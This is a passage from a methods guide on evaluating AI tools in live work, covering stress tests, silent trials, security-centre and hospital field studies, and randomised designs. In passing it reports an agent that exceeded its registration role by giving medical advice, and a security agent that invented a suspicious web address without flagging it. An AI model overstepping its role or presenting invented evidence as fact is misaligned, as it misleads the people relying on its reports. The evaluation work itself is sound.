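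A unit is saturated when current demands have used up its capacity to respond. The risk of saturation depends on how its remaining capacity compares with what current and coming events will need. At 16 alerts an hour, the analysts have 8 minutes to spare each hour, but an outage adds 80 minutes of work. At 8 alerts an hour, they have 64 minutes to spare, and an outage adds only 40.

A unit close to saturation can still get help from neighbouring units. If the response team lends the busiest desk one analyst during the outage, three people can handle 15 alerts an hour. Only 4 alerts are waiting after four hours, and the desk clears them in 3.5 hours instead of 21. Woods calls this willingness to help reciprocity, in which one unit gives up some of its limited resources and trusts the other to do the same later. The response team's own work suffers in the meantime, so a manager who judges each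 team only by its own targets discourages such loans.

Woods describes three ways this ability to stretch breaks down, and an evaluator can look for each during a test. People may respond too slowly to keep up with events, so the queue keeps growing. Groups may work at cross-purposes, for example if the analysts clear their own queue by escalating every doubtful alert and overwhelm the senior analyst. Or people may stick to an outdated approach, for example by still trusting summaries that have become unreliable.

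The theory is better at suggesting what to look for than at predicting results. Evaluators can also stage only the failures they think of, so these tests show only indirectly how people would handle a real surprise. They can reduce this problem by not telling participants what will fail and by changing the failure between sessions.

### Running a reliability stress test

Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, proposes the Resilience Stress Test, which measures how much of people's performance survives when AI assistance gets worse. The procedure has four steps:

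1. Name the function to protect, such as the share of alerts that analysts judge correctly within 30 minutes.
2. Measure a stable baseline on comparable cases.
3. Degrade or remove the tool in a way chosen beforehand. People notice quickly when a tool disappears, but they may not notice when it becomes unreliable. In a simulated cyberattack by Willing, Dresen and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioral responses to a cyber attack in a hospital environment*, only 12 of 20 intensive care nurses realised that their patient monitors were wrong.
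4. Keep measuring for long enough to see whether performance recovers, and record what people do, such as how often they accept advice and whom they call.

The evaluator then divides each later score *q* by the baseline *q₀*, which gives *p* = *q* / *q₀*, the share of the baseline that people still achieve. For blocks of equal length, the measures are:

Deepest loss: D = 1 − the lowest *p*

Accumulated loss: L = the average of (1 − *p*) over all blocks

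Function retained: FR = 1 − L

Blocks above the baseline count as zero loss, so a good block cannot cancel a bad one. (With continuous measurements, an integral over time replaces the average.) Suppose the baseline is 0.80 and the tool then becomes unreliable for four blocks:

| Block | Score | Share of baseline | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.72 | 90% | 10% |
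| 4 | 0.80 | 100% | 0% |

The deepest loss is 40%. The accumulated loss is (40 + 30 + 10 + 0) ÷ 4 = 20%, so people retained 80% of the function. If recovery means a lasting return to 90% of the baseline, people recovered in the third block.

A team that scored 0.64 in all four blocks would also retain 80%, and its deepest loss would be only 20%, but it would never recover. Evaluators therefore need to report all three results. They also need to state the test's length, because four more blocks at 0.80 would raise the function retained to 90% even if no one coped better.

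The choice of baseline matters just as much. If the 0.80 includes the tool's help, and similar analysts who never had the tool score 0.72, a fall to 0.72 is simply the loss of that help. Only a further fall shows that the failure disrupted people or that they had come to depend on the tool. A comparison group without the tool can separate the two. In a reading experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people solved 76% of the problems after losing AI help, compared with 89% for people who never had it. (Loss of skill over months of use needs a separate study.)

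Evaluators can also raise the stress in steps and find the highest level at which performance is still acceptable. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) uses this measure for robots and similar systems and calls it stress capacity. For the triage desk, stress capacity could be the highest number of alerts per hour at which analysts without the tool still meet the 30-minute limit.

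### Tests on five existing datasets

Liu tried the measures on public data from five experiments with 1,074 participants. Only one experiment, in which 100 people chose chess moves, changed the AI's reliability partway through. For one group, the AI's accuracy fell from 80% to 20% after the twentieth of thirty problems. The group's share of good final moves dropped from 70% to 21% over the next five problems, then rose to 33%. By these measures, the deepest loss was 70%, and the group retained 39% of the function. Moves that people chose before seeing the advice showed no comparable drop, which suggests that the bad advice caused the drop in final moves. But the baseline included the AI's earlier help, so even someone who ignored all the bad advice might have scored lower than before.

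The other experiments contained occasional wrong advice, so Liu compared people's answers before and after they saw it. In an art task with 244 people, the share of correct answers fell from 51% to 34%. In a dermatology task with 223 people, who had 15.5 years' experience on average, it fell from 51% to 44%. The tasks were different, so experience may not explain the smaller fall.

In the art task, people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (correlation −0.42). A person who seems resilient to bad advice may therefore be ignoring the tool altogether. This pattern was weaker in dermatology, but participants there were also reluctant to change their minds. They kept 85% of their correct answers when the advice was wrong, but when they were wrong and the advice was right, they switched to the correct answer only 10% of the time.

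An evaluator should report how well people perform when the tool's advice is good alongside the results of the stress test. Imagine a compulsory pause that raises analysts' accuracy from 40% to 60% when a summary is wrong, but lowers it from 90% to 85% when the summary is right. If one summary in eight is wrong, the pause lowers overall accuracy from about 84% to 82%. It raises overall accuracy only if more than one summary in five is wrong, so it might make sense as a setting that a supervisor switches on when the tool seems unreliable.

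The remaining two datasets show how easily an evaluator can misread a result. In a trip-planning task with 258 people, scores under wrong advice varied greatly with trip difficulty, but most of this variation existed before anyone saw the advice, and the average score barely moved, from 47% before to 46% after. In a logical reasoning task with 249 people, a tutorial helped those who had misjudged their own performance to judge it more accurately, but accuracy under wrong advice barely changed (−1.4 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −8.9 to 6.0). Training can therefore improve self-assessment without helping people cope with a bad tool.

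Liu had looked at these datasets while developing the method, so they illustrate the method more than they test it independently. None of the participants had to deal with a growing queue or a deteriorating patient.

### Miscalculated scores at a child-welfare hotline

An accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides older evidence from real work. In August 2016, the county gave its child-welfare hotline a tool that scored each family's risk from 1 to 20. Call workers used the score, the call and administrative records to decide whether to send a case for investigation. They needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate if the predicted risk that a child would be placed outside the home was high enough. The county later discovered that a fault had fed wrong values, often zeros, into the model, making some displayed scores too high or too low.

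In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with workers' decisions up to December 2017. Workers sent 66% of the cases that the tool had marked for mandatory investigation to be investigated, but only 57% of those marked by mistake. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The investigations mostly supported the workers' decisions. More than half of the investigated families with underestimated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

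Workers were less successful at catching scores that were too high, and did so noticeably more often only in the highest range. More than half of the cases marked by mistake were still investigated. The recalculated score is only what the model should have displayed, not the child's actual risk. Many of the errors were small.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers could still see the correct information in the original records and had learned to make these decisions without a score. But the participants in the nurse experiment could also see the patients' data, and misleading predictions still led them astray, so access to the data is not enough by itself. The hotline workers had more experience of making decisions unaided, and they had also heard the call, which gave them information that did not pass through the tool. An evaluator could stage the same failure for experienced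 workers and for recruits who have never worked without the score. In another simulation, the evaluator could also corrupt the underlying records, so that checking them would no longer expose the error.

### When an agent gets into trouble

An AI agent may respond to a failure by trying another route or by handing the problem to people. *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (Bai, Ding and Taylor, 2026) examined how agents' responses change as problems accumulate. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each attempted twelve simulated healthcare tasks, such as registering emergency patients. Each model attempted each task five times, for 120 runs in total. Each run had light, medium and heavy phases. Every phase added a technical problem, a problem with the person the agent was serving, and a staffing or workflow problem, while earlier problems remained unresolved.

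| Agents' action plans, out of 120 | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involve human support | 10 | 111 | 120 |
| Depend on a person to complete the core task | 0 | 54 | 88 |
| Ask for an urgent response | 0 | 61 | 102 |

In the light phase, the agents mostly recovered on their own, and 104 of the plans used a retry, another route or a similar fallback, compared with only 31 in the heavy phase. Every heavy-phase plan involved human support, but only 62 made a concrete request to an identifiable role or team. The other 58 left people to work out who should do what. Some agents also went beyond their role. For example, a registration agent told a bleeding patient how to apply pressure to the wound, which might help the patient but is not a registration clerk's job.

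Asking for help is often right, and Bai and colleagues did not judge whether each response was appropriate. They recommend that a handover name a recipient, state the request and the evidence, say what the agent will keep doing, and continue until the recipient acknowledges it. An evaluator can check each of these and time the work they create. If a fault affects 20 agents at once and 73% of them need a person, as in the heavy phase, about 15 handovers arrive together. At 8 minutes each, just understanding them takes about two hours of staff time.

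The agents only described what they would do in scripted situations. They used no real tools, and nobody answered their requests. The study can therefore show when these two models turn to people, but not whether the people can cope.

### What individual scores miss about teams

A team's result depends partly on who gets which problem. In *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026), a remote and a local operator dealt with robot failures. When an adaptive method replaced random assignment, the share of failures the team resolved in time rose from 69% to 85%. Local operators succeeded nearly every time under both methods, while remote operators improved from 40.5% to 55%. If each operator had handled half the failures, the adaptive method's success rates would have given a team score of only about 78%, so part of the gain probably came from sending the local operator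 more of the failures, which testing each operator separately would not have revealed.

Individual scores can also make a team look safer than it is. One wrong summary can mislead two analysts in the same cases, and when it does, the second analyst's check adds little. Liu calls these shared errors common-mode failures and recommends measuring the team's output while all its members face the same fault.

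In *Human Resilience in the AI Era*, Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025) distinguish a person's ability to keep going under stress from a group's ability to support and correct its members, and from an organisation's ability to learn from problems it has detected. They acknowledge that causal evidence specific to AI is still emerging. Evaluators can apply this distinction by recording who corrected whom, who asked for help, and whether anyone changed the procedure afterwards.

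Neighbouring units may be unable to help if they have lost the same system. Bae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training*, cite a study of 39 IT outages that disrupted emergency care in Dutch hospitals over 20 years. All of them led to an emergency department closing, and 44% affected several sites at once. A plan to borrow an analyst from the response team has the same weakness if that team uses the same tool.

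### Rehearsing an outage safely

Evaluators should give people deliberately wrong outputs only in simulations. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that a randomised field trial of miscalculated scores would be unethical. Removing the tool from live work can be acceptable if people have a tested fallback and somebody can restore the tool quickly.

Bae and colleagues rehearsed a hospital-wide IT failure without affecting live care. In July 2024, 60 staff of a South Korean hospital sat at computers and guided seven simulated patients through a virtual copy of its outpatient department, from registration to payment. All seven patients completed the process, in 25 to 47 minutes each. The exercise exposed problems that the hospital could fix, such as an emergency prescribing program that did not sort orders for the laboratory, pharmacy and radiology. But seven patients were unlikely to overload 60 staff,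 all the staff had taken part in the previous year's exercise, and the scenario assumed that the network still worked. The rehearsal therefore tested whether the fallback functioned, but provided little evidence of how much work it could handle.

Longer failures need more preparation. Before the 72-hour exercise described in *Resilience against IT attacks in hospitals*, a German university hospital spent eight months examining every process that depended on IT and creating paper fallbacks where necessary. The pharmacy, laboratory, radiology department and computing centre then practised working without IT, while the hospital's command team ran a staff exercise.

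Planned maintenance is an easier opportunity to test how staff cope. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes an upgrade that shut down a hospital's information system from 2:00 to 3:30 a.m., when the hospital had 1,936 inpatients. Staff knew about the shutdown in advance and issued 22 prescriptions through an emergency system. Each prescription took an average of 18 minutes and 40 seconds to complete. These times were measured during real work, but a busy morning would test the emergency system much harder.

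The triage centre could begin with simulated failures and then withdraw the summaries during a quiet shift. The tool would keep running with its output hidden, and an extra analyst would stand by. The shift lead would restore the summaries if a real attack needed everyone's attention or if six alerts were waiting. At 12 alerts an hour, the queue would reach six after three hours and take about 70 minutes to clear. If the test goes well, the centre can repeat it on busier shifts. Woods reports that organisations running critical digital services accept small failures even during important periods and review them afterwards without blaming anyone. These organisations expect the next failure to be different, so the reviews aim to build general skills, such as recognising anomalies and coordinating across roles.

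Unplanned outages are useful too, provided somebody records them. In *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence*, the protocol for a trial of fracture-detection software, clinicians return to standard care whenever the tool is down, and the researchers log each outage centrally. The record should continue after the system comes back. *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438* describes a hospital in the Cleveland Clinic's network that lost its connection during a ransomware attack in 2020. Radiologists wrote their reports on paper and stored images on discs. When the network returned, staff had to send the images to the archive by hand, dictate the reports again and match everything to the patients' records.

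## Watching the tool in live work

Staged cases and rehearsals leave out much of a working shift, such as half-finished tickets and patients who have been waiting for hours. To see how a tool fits into these conditions, evaluators have to watch it in live work. They can limit the risk by first running the tool with its output hidden from operators, then letting a few operators use it under observation.

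### Silent running

In silent running, the tool processes live data, but operators never see its output. Other names for this include "silent trial" and "shadow evaluation" (McCradden, London and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence in context*, 2025). *STEP* (2026), which describes software for silent trials in pathology, explains that such trials can show whether the tool gets the data it needs, runs reliably, and produces results early enough to act on.

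*DEPLOYR* (2023), which presents a system for connecting AI models to hospital records, describes two faults that silent running can reveal. First, the tool may be linked to the wrong data, which can easily happen if developers trained it on a research database and it now reads live records. Second, developers may have selected their training cases using facts known only later. For example, if they left out patients who moved to another hospital within a day, the live tool will still process these patients' records, because nobody can identify them at admission.

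Suppose the security centre runs its alert-summarising tool silently for 30 nights, with 64 alerts a night, producing 1,920 summaries. If 5% appear only after the analyst has decided, 96 would have been useless however accurate they were. An evaluator who reads 200 summaries and finds important omissions in 25 can estimate the omission rate at roughly 8% to 17%. But at the rates assumed for the staged cases, the month would include only about 5 real attacks with a faulty summary. Hospitals often run such trials for longer. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*, which covers tools that predict patient deterioration, found that silent evaluations lasted from two weeks to ten months, averaging 4.4 months.

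The results can be hard to score because staff are still treating the patients. Suppose a silent alert flags 20 patients, of whom 12 deteriorate. Nurses had noticed the same signs in 5 of the other 8 and treated those patients early. Judged by who deteriorated, 60% of the flags were correct, although 85% of the flagged patients were in real danger. *The silent trial* reports a similar difficulty with a tool for detecting obstructed kidneys. The researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient had surgery, but the decision to operate also depends on what the patient wants and how the surgeon judges the case.

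Silent running also cannot measure joint performance, because it does not show how often nurses would act on the flags or how carefully they would watch unflagged patients.

A variant gets operators' opinions without influencing their decisions. In *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024), five nurses and five junior doctors in Singapore had to make each clinical decision as usual before they could question the chatbot and record whether its answers matched. This shows where people and the tool disagree, but people who have already committed to a decision may judge an answer by whether it supports them.

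Before a silent run starts, somebody should also decide what happens if the hidden output seems to reveal an emergency. A clinician who isn't treating the patients could check the most urgent flags and log every intervention, so that evaluators can analyse those cases separately.

### Matching three records of the same case

In the next stage, a few operators use the tool on real cases. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a limited rollout, careful monitoring and stopping criteria set in advance when a language model directly influences what users do. The security centre might pause its pilot if an analyst closes a real attack as harmless after reading a faulty summary, or if more than six alerts have waited over an hour. The centre should also log every change to the model or its instructions, so that it can tell which version produced each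 result.

Evaluators then need to match the tool's log, the observer's notes and the final work record for each case. Here is an invented example:

| Record | What it shows for one alert |
|---|---|
| Tool log | At 02:14 the summary rates the alert as urgent and recommends isolating the machine |
| Observer's notes | The analyst reads the summary and phones the owner, who is testing a backup |
| Final record | At 02:21 the analyst closes the alert as harmless, with the summary pasted in and the recommendation deleted |

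The log and the final record show that the analyst overrode the tool. Without the observer, the override could look like carelessness, because neither record includes the phone call. Observers can't attend every shift, so evaluators should at least interview analysts about a sample of the unobserved overrides while they still remember them.

Matching the tool's logs to the final records requires both systems to share a case number and have clocks that agree. Evaluators should also collect the same final records and times for cases that operators handle without the tool. They should report how many cases they could not match, because a tool that often crashes may leave no log for the cases where it failed.

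### An AI agent in a university security centre

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed example of such matching. Two doctoral students worked as entry-level analysts in a large university's security operations centre during a 14-month participant observation. Most of the analysts there were also students. The researchers noticed that analysts spent much of their shifts copying values between systems and comparatively little time judging whether an alert was a real intrusion.

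They built an AI agent to do the copying. Given a ticket, it looks up outside addresses in threat databases, searches the logs for the internal machine involved, traces that machine to its owner, and drafts a report in the centre's usual format. The agent can only read from the centre's systems, so it cannot block traffic or close a ticket. It runs on the centre's own hardware, mostly with GLM-4.7-Flash, a fairly small open model.

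The two students used the agent first. For the last four months, they offered it as an option to analysts whom the managers considered experienced. By the end of July 2026, six analysts had used it on a total of 108 tickets, and three of them accounted for 100 of those.

For each ticket, the researchers compared the agent's transcript with the report the analyst filed. They used 30 yes-or-no codes, such as whether the analyst had used the draft word for word, added screenshots or asked the agent for missing evidence. Two researchers coded 30 tickets separately, settled their differences and refined the definitions. They then coded the other 78 separately and agreed on 2,322 of 2,340 decisions. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was 0.965 out of 1.

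They also calculated a "draft reuse" score for how much the wording of the draft and the final report overlapped, ignoring formatting, capital letters and word order. Drafts that analysts used word for word had a median score of 99.6%. Reports that analysts wrote from scratch still had a median of 51.3%, because both texts named the same machines and addresses, so a score of 50% means almost no reuse.

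The median score for all tickets was 96.7%. Analysts tended to keep nearly all of a draft or write most of the report themselves, with 59 tickets scoring at least 95%, 28 below 75%, and only 21 in between. But the score is a poor measure of whether analysts accepted the agent's judgement, because changing "malicious" to "benign" in a long report barely affects it. The software also gives 100% whenever all the words in one text appear in the other, so an analyst can delete whole paragraphs without lowering the score.

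The codes were more informative. Analysts kept at least some of the draft's content in 98 tickets (91%), its verdict in 72 (67%) and its recommendation in 74 (69%). In the other 34 tickets they deleted the recommended action but usually kept most of the rest.

| Agent's verdict | Tickets | Recommendation kept | Recommendation deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 16 | 24 |
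| Malicious | 30 | 20 | 10 |

The 69% figure overstates how acceptable the agent's advice was. When the agent gives a benign verdict, it recommends no action, so analysts have nothing to delete. In the 70 tickets with an uncertain or malicious verdict, analysts kept 36 of the recommendations, or 51%.

### What local knowledge explained

Analysts closed 26 of the 40 uncertain tickets as benign and deleted the agent's stated uncertainty. Fifteen of the 26 involved one type of alert, which reports a connection to a tunnel service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Such a connection looks suspicious by itself, but students at this university run their own devices, and analysts knew that tunnels were common. None of the agent's data sources contained that fact, so Banstola and colleagues attribute the agent's uncertainty to missing background knowledge rather than faulty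 reasoning.

This explanation is plausible, but nobody checked whether the 15 connections were in fact harmless. According to a sample alert in the study, a known attacker uses the same service. If one tunnel alert in a hundred were a real attack, 15 in a row would still be harmless 86% of the time, so analysts could easily get used to treating these alerts as harmless and then miss a real attack. One analyst also told the agent that nothing ending in the university's own domain was malicious. The codebook describes messages of this kind as "local ground truth", but an intruder who takes over a university computer would also have an address in that domain.

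Analysts filled other gaps more safely, using local knowledge. In 12 tickets, the agent searched for a device, a user or the contents of the traffic and found nothing, so the analyst supplied the information by hand.

Analysts also caught some plain mistakes. One alert linked to a known malware sample as background reading, and the agent reported the malware as if it were on the machine. In another ticket, the agent invented a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. Nothing in the draft showed that the address was invented, and the analyst found out only by asking where it had come from.

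### Testing the study's claims

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the agent saved its three main users 30% to 50% of the time per ticket. They measured the time from loading a ticket into the agent to closing it. They compared this with the time each analyst had estimated, before getting the agent, for handling a ticket by hand.

| Analyst | Tickets | Median minutes with the agent | Estimated minutes by hand |
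|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 | 10 to 20 |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 | About 15, or up to 60 for a novel ticket |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 | 8 for a routine ticket, 20 to 30 for a complex one |

A3's saving is about 49% if the 15-minute figure is right. A2's could be anywhere from 1% to 50%. A5 said the agent saved 10 minutes per ticket, which is impossible on a routine ticket that takes 8 minutes. The measured times include interruptions, so the analysts may have saved more than the table shows. But people judge their own speed badly, as the trial with software developers showed. The centre's systems did not record when analysts started a ticket by hand. Adding that timestamp before the pilot would have given a much better baseline.

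It would not have solved the problem of voluntary use, because analysts chose which tickets to give the agent. Suppose simple tickets take 8 minutes and complex ones 25, with or without the tool. If 80% of the tickets that analysts give the tool are simple, compared with 40% of the rest, the average is 11.4 minutes with the tool and 18.2 without it. The tool then appears to save 37% of the time, although it saves none. Comparing tickets of the same type helps, and a randomised comparison deals with the problem more thoroughly.

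The study's account of trust depends on a change made on 28 May, when the researchers had the agent start attaching screenshots of the pages it had searched. Until then, it had reported its search results as text, and analysts were reluctant to rely on them. Median draft reuse rose from 50.0% to 96.7% after the change, but the first figure comes from only three tickets, and Banstola and colleagues do not treat it as a controlled baseline. The share of all tickets that analysts gave the agent is more persuasive, rising from 1.4% in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four. Analysts were also getting used to the agent over this period, and many had written their own instructions for it, so the screenshots may explain only part of the increase.

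Screenshots make the evidence easier to check, but their presence in a ticket does not prove that anyone checked it. After the change, analysts kept at least some of the agent's screenshots in 90% of the tickets. They had always attached screenshots to their reports, so they may have valued the agent partly for saving them this chore. An observer could record whether analysts open and read the images before filing them.

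Analysts who wrote their own instructions reused a median of 98.2% of the drafts, compared with 69.8% under the original instructions. Banstola and colleagues interpret this as a benefit of letting people shape the agent. But enthusiasts may be more likely to write instructions, and a draft in an analyst's preferred layout needs less rewriting even if the investigation behind it is no better.

The people who built the agent also evaluated it. They acknowledge the risk of bias and point to the logs as objective evidence. Logs can't remove this bias entirely, because somebody still has to decide what to count. The headline 91% includes tickets where only part of the text survived. Counting only tickets with at least 95% reuse gives 55%. The coders' high agreement shows that they applied the definitions consistently, but another team might have chosen different definitions.

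The largest gap is that nobody independently checked the verdicts. When an analyst and the agent agree, they may both be wrong, especially since the analyst has read the agent's reasoning. Other analysts could redo some of the tickets, as Banstola and colleagues suggest for a next step. They should work without seeing the draft, and the sample should include tickets where everyone agreed. Even if they find no errors in 60 tickets, the true error rate could be as high as about 5%.

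Missed attacks are the main worry here. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of 25 security practitioners, participants worried less about false alarms and more about missing attacks through over-reliance as they delegated more to language models. Banstola and colleagues think their observations ease the concern about overtrust, because analysts corrected the agent. But most of these corrections made the verdict milder. Analysts changed 33 uncertain or malicious verdicts to benign, and closed only 2 tickets as more serious than the agent had suggested. If some of those 33 were real attacks, Banstola and colleagues would have counted the analysts' mistakes as healthy scepticism.

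A longer pilot may not settle this either. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large security operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. The university's tickets may have included a larger share, but evaluators would still learn little about subtle attacks from a pilot of a hundred or so tickets, so they would have to stage some.

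### Ten months of queries without outcomes

An older study shows what evaluators can learn from tool logs alone. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire asked GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31% of the questions were about computer commands, typically what a command does. Another 22% were requests for help with writing, and 11% were about code. Daily use grew from fewer than 10 questions to more than 30, although roughly 600 of the 3,090 questions came from one analyst.

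Only about 4% of the questions asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts mostly want evidence and context so they can decide for themselves. That may be true, but GPT-4 was poorly placed to judge a whole case because it had no access to the company's systems and analysts were not allowed to give it confidential data. Its explanations of commands also often pointed out suspicious behaviour, so analysts could get something close to a verdict without asking for one.

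The 4% is consistent with the university study, where analysts kept 67% of the verdicts. The 4% measures how often analysts asked for a judgement, while the 67% measures how often they kept one that the agent always supplied. An agent that gives a verdict on every ticket gives analysts many more opportunities to rely on its judgement, whether or not they would have asked for it.

Singh and colleagues did not have the outcomes of the investigations, so they could not tell whether the answers made decisions faster or better. Their logs also don't make clear why some people stopped using the tool. Thirteen analysts used it for only a month or two, and nine of them showed no sign of frustration. One of the others stopped after two wrong answers in a row. The participants were volunteers, some perhaps attracted by the tool's novelty. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* describes a planned follow-up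 with two years of data and evidence about analysts' experiences. Linking each question to its ticket would help even more.

### Hidden work around the tool

Much of the work that makes a tool useful appears in neither its log nor the official procedure. Some of the clearest examples come from field studies in health care, including several of older forms of AI.

In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease in Thailand. Over eight months, they visited 11 clinics to observe and interview nurses. The nurses photographed patients' eyes, and the system was supposed to return a result within minutes. It rejected more than a fifth of the images as too poor to assess, according to the MIT Technology Review article *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses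 often worked in bad light and screened dozens of patients an hour, and some spent time retaking or editing rejected photographs. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and one nurse said that they had screened only 10 patients in the first two hours.

Patients did hidden work too. If the system rejected their images, they had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. In response, the researchers changed the study's protocol so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images with the patient's records before deciding on a referral (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a prospective study of screening in Thailand, reports 94.7% accuracy for sight-threatening disease, but that figure doesn't measure how many photographs nurses retook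 or how many unnecessary trips patients made.

In other cases, the hidden work was mostly social. Sepsis Watch, a system at Duke University's hospital, estimates which emergency patients may develop sepsis, a dangerous complication of infection. Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation* (2020), describe how its introduction disrupted working relationships, which people then had to repair. Rapid response nurses received the warnings and passed them on to doctors, some of whom were indifferent or suspicious. One nurse, Dina Sarro, recalled in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* that she had no good answer when doctors asked why the system had flagged a patient. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* describes how the nurses used what they knew about the doctors' schedules to develop new ways to deliver the warnings, though a tool log would record only that the system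 had sent them.

*Invisible clinical labor driving the successful integration of AI in healthcare* (2022) uses three case studies to describe similar work, from labelling training data to telling colleagues how to use the output. One tool lists patients whose heart failure may have become advanced. A nurse reviews the list, finds each patient's current doctor, explains the risk, and arranges an appointment if the doctor agrees. The nurse also removes patients the tool listed by mistake. One had been in hospital five times, which looked like advanced heart failure, but the cause was COVID-19 and the patient had recovered.

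Evaluators can measure such work by following a few outputs from start to finish and timing everyone who handles them.

Some effects of introducing an AI tool come from the changes made to prepare for it. Wilson, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Designing for situated AI-human decision making*, studied a tool that suggests how British family doctors' practices should handle patients' requests. To prepare for it, the developer replaced eight time-based labels, such as "24-hour", with three descriptions: urgent, soon and routine. Each old label had a new equivalent, yet the proportion of cases in each category changed significantly before the algorithm had made any suggestions. A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed this change to the algorithm. Evaluators can separate the effect of the labels from that of the suggestions by introducing the new labels during silent running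 and showing the suggestions later.

Wilson and colleagues also found that the changes altered the work of booking appointments, but they could not study this further. Staff at some practices used the new features so little that evaluators struggled to find anything to observe when they visited. Those visits were still informative, because a practice that ignores a tool gets no benefit from it, and averages from enthusiastic sites would not show this.

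### Telling a useful workaround from a warning sign

The workarounds in the field studies include both sensible adaptations and risky shortcuts, and the same action can be either. Evaluators can start by asking whether a workaround adds information or only gets past an obstacle. The heart failure nurse adds a fact the tool lacks. Retaking a blurred photograph also adds information, but editing the old one may only get it past a quality check meant to prevent unreliable results.

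They then need to look at outcomes, particularly for cases the workaround hides. Suppose the nurse dismisses 60 of the 200 patients on the tool's lists, and a cardiologist reviews 30 of those 60 without knowing the nurse's decision. If one of the 30 needed an appointment, the nurse's judgement is probably preventing many unnecessary visits while missing few patients who need one. If nine did, the hospital has a serious problem, even if everyone is pleased with the shorter list.

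| Workaround | Evidence that it is useful | Evidence of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse edits a rejected eye photograph | Specialists reach the same result from a fresh photograph | The edited image hides signs of disease |
| An analyst deletes the agent's uncertainty | The device's owner confirms a harmless explanation | Nobody contacted the owner, or the owner knows nothing about the connection |
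| A nurse relays warnings by phone | Doctors see patients sooner, whoever is on shift | Warnings go unanswered when one particular nurse is away |

It also helps to compare quiet and busy shifts. If analysts close 10% of tunnel alerts without identifying the device on quiet nights but 60% on busy ones, they are probably using local knowledge to clear the queue. A workaround can also help patients and still point to a problem in the organisation. The Sepsis Watch nurses' phone calls may be excellent practice, but a hospital that gives them no time for these calls relies on their goodwill, which could run out during a busy winter.

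Even a useful workaround needs care when someone builds it into the tool. When the Thai researchers changed their protocol, they still had a specialist look at every rejected image as a safeguard. The security centre could similarly give its agent a list of students who have registered a tunnel. If it instead told the agent to treat all tunnels as harmless, an attacker could use one without anyone checking.

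## Running a randomised comparison in live work

In the university security centre, analysts chose which tickets to give the agent, so its time savings were hard to judge. A randomised comparison avoids this problem by letting chance decide who uses the tool, or which cases it is used on. Apart from the tool, the groups should then differ only by luck.

A randomised trial costs more than a pilot and withholds a possibly useful tool from some people for weeks or months. It is worth running if earlier tests suggest the tool is safe to try but leave real doubt about whether it helps, and if someone is prepared to change or drop the tool when the result is disappointing. A vendor that plans to replace the model next month should wait until then to run the trial.

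The trial also needs enough cases. Suppose alerts take analysts 12 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a saving of 2 minutes, the centre needs about 400 alerts with summaries and 400 without, which would take 13 nights. Missed attacks are much harder to study. If one alert in fifty is a real attack and analysts miss 10% of those, detecting a fall to 5% takes about 430 real attacks in each group, which would take 22 months. The centre could sensibly measure time in a live trial and missed attacks with staged cases.

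### What to randomise

| Unit | In the triage example | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | The software shows summaries for a random half of alerts | Needs the fewest alerts | Each analyst works both with and without the tool |
| People | Half the analysts get summaries | Nobody has to alternate | Analysts differ in skill and share tips |
| Teams | Some shift teams get summaries | Includes effects on colleagues | There are few teams, and staff move between them |
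| Sites | Some of the company's centres get summaries | Groups have little contact | There are very few sites, and they differ a lot |

Contamination occurs when someone who has used the tool carries its influence into cases without it. For example, the tool's summaries might teach an analyst to check whether two machines share an administrator account, and the analyst then does this for every alert. Suppose the tool raises accuracy by 10 percentage points, but half of this benefit carries over to the cases without it. The trial would show a gain of 5 points and need four times as many cases to detect it. Contamination can also exaggerate the benefit, because people who are used to a tool may do worse without it than people who never had it, as in the reading experiment.

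Randomising people, teams or sites reduces contamination but requires more data. Cases handled by the same person or site tend to turn out alike, so each extra case adds less information than an independent one would. The design effect measures how many times more cases the trial needs:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of cases in each cluster (each person, team or site), and *ρ* is the correlation between cases in the same cluster. With *ρ* = 0.02, the same 4,000 alerts can be worth very different amounts:

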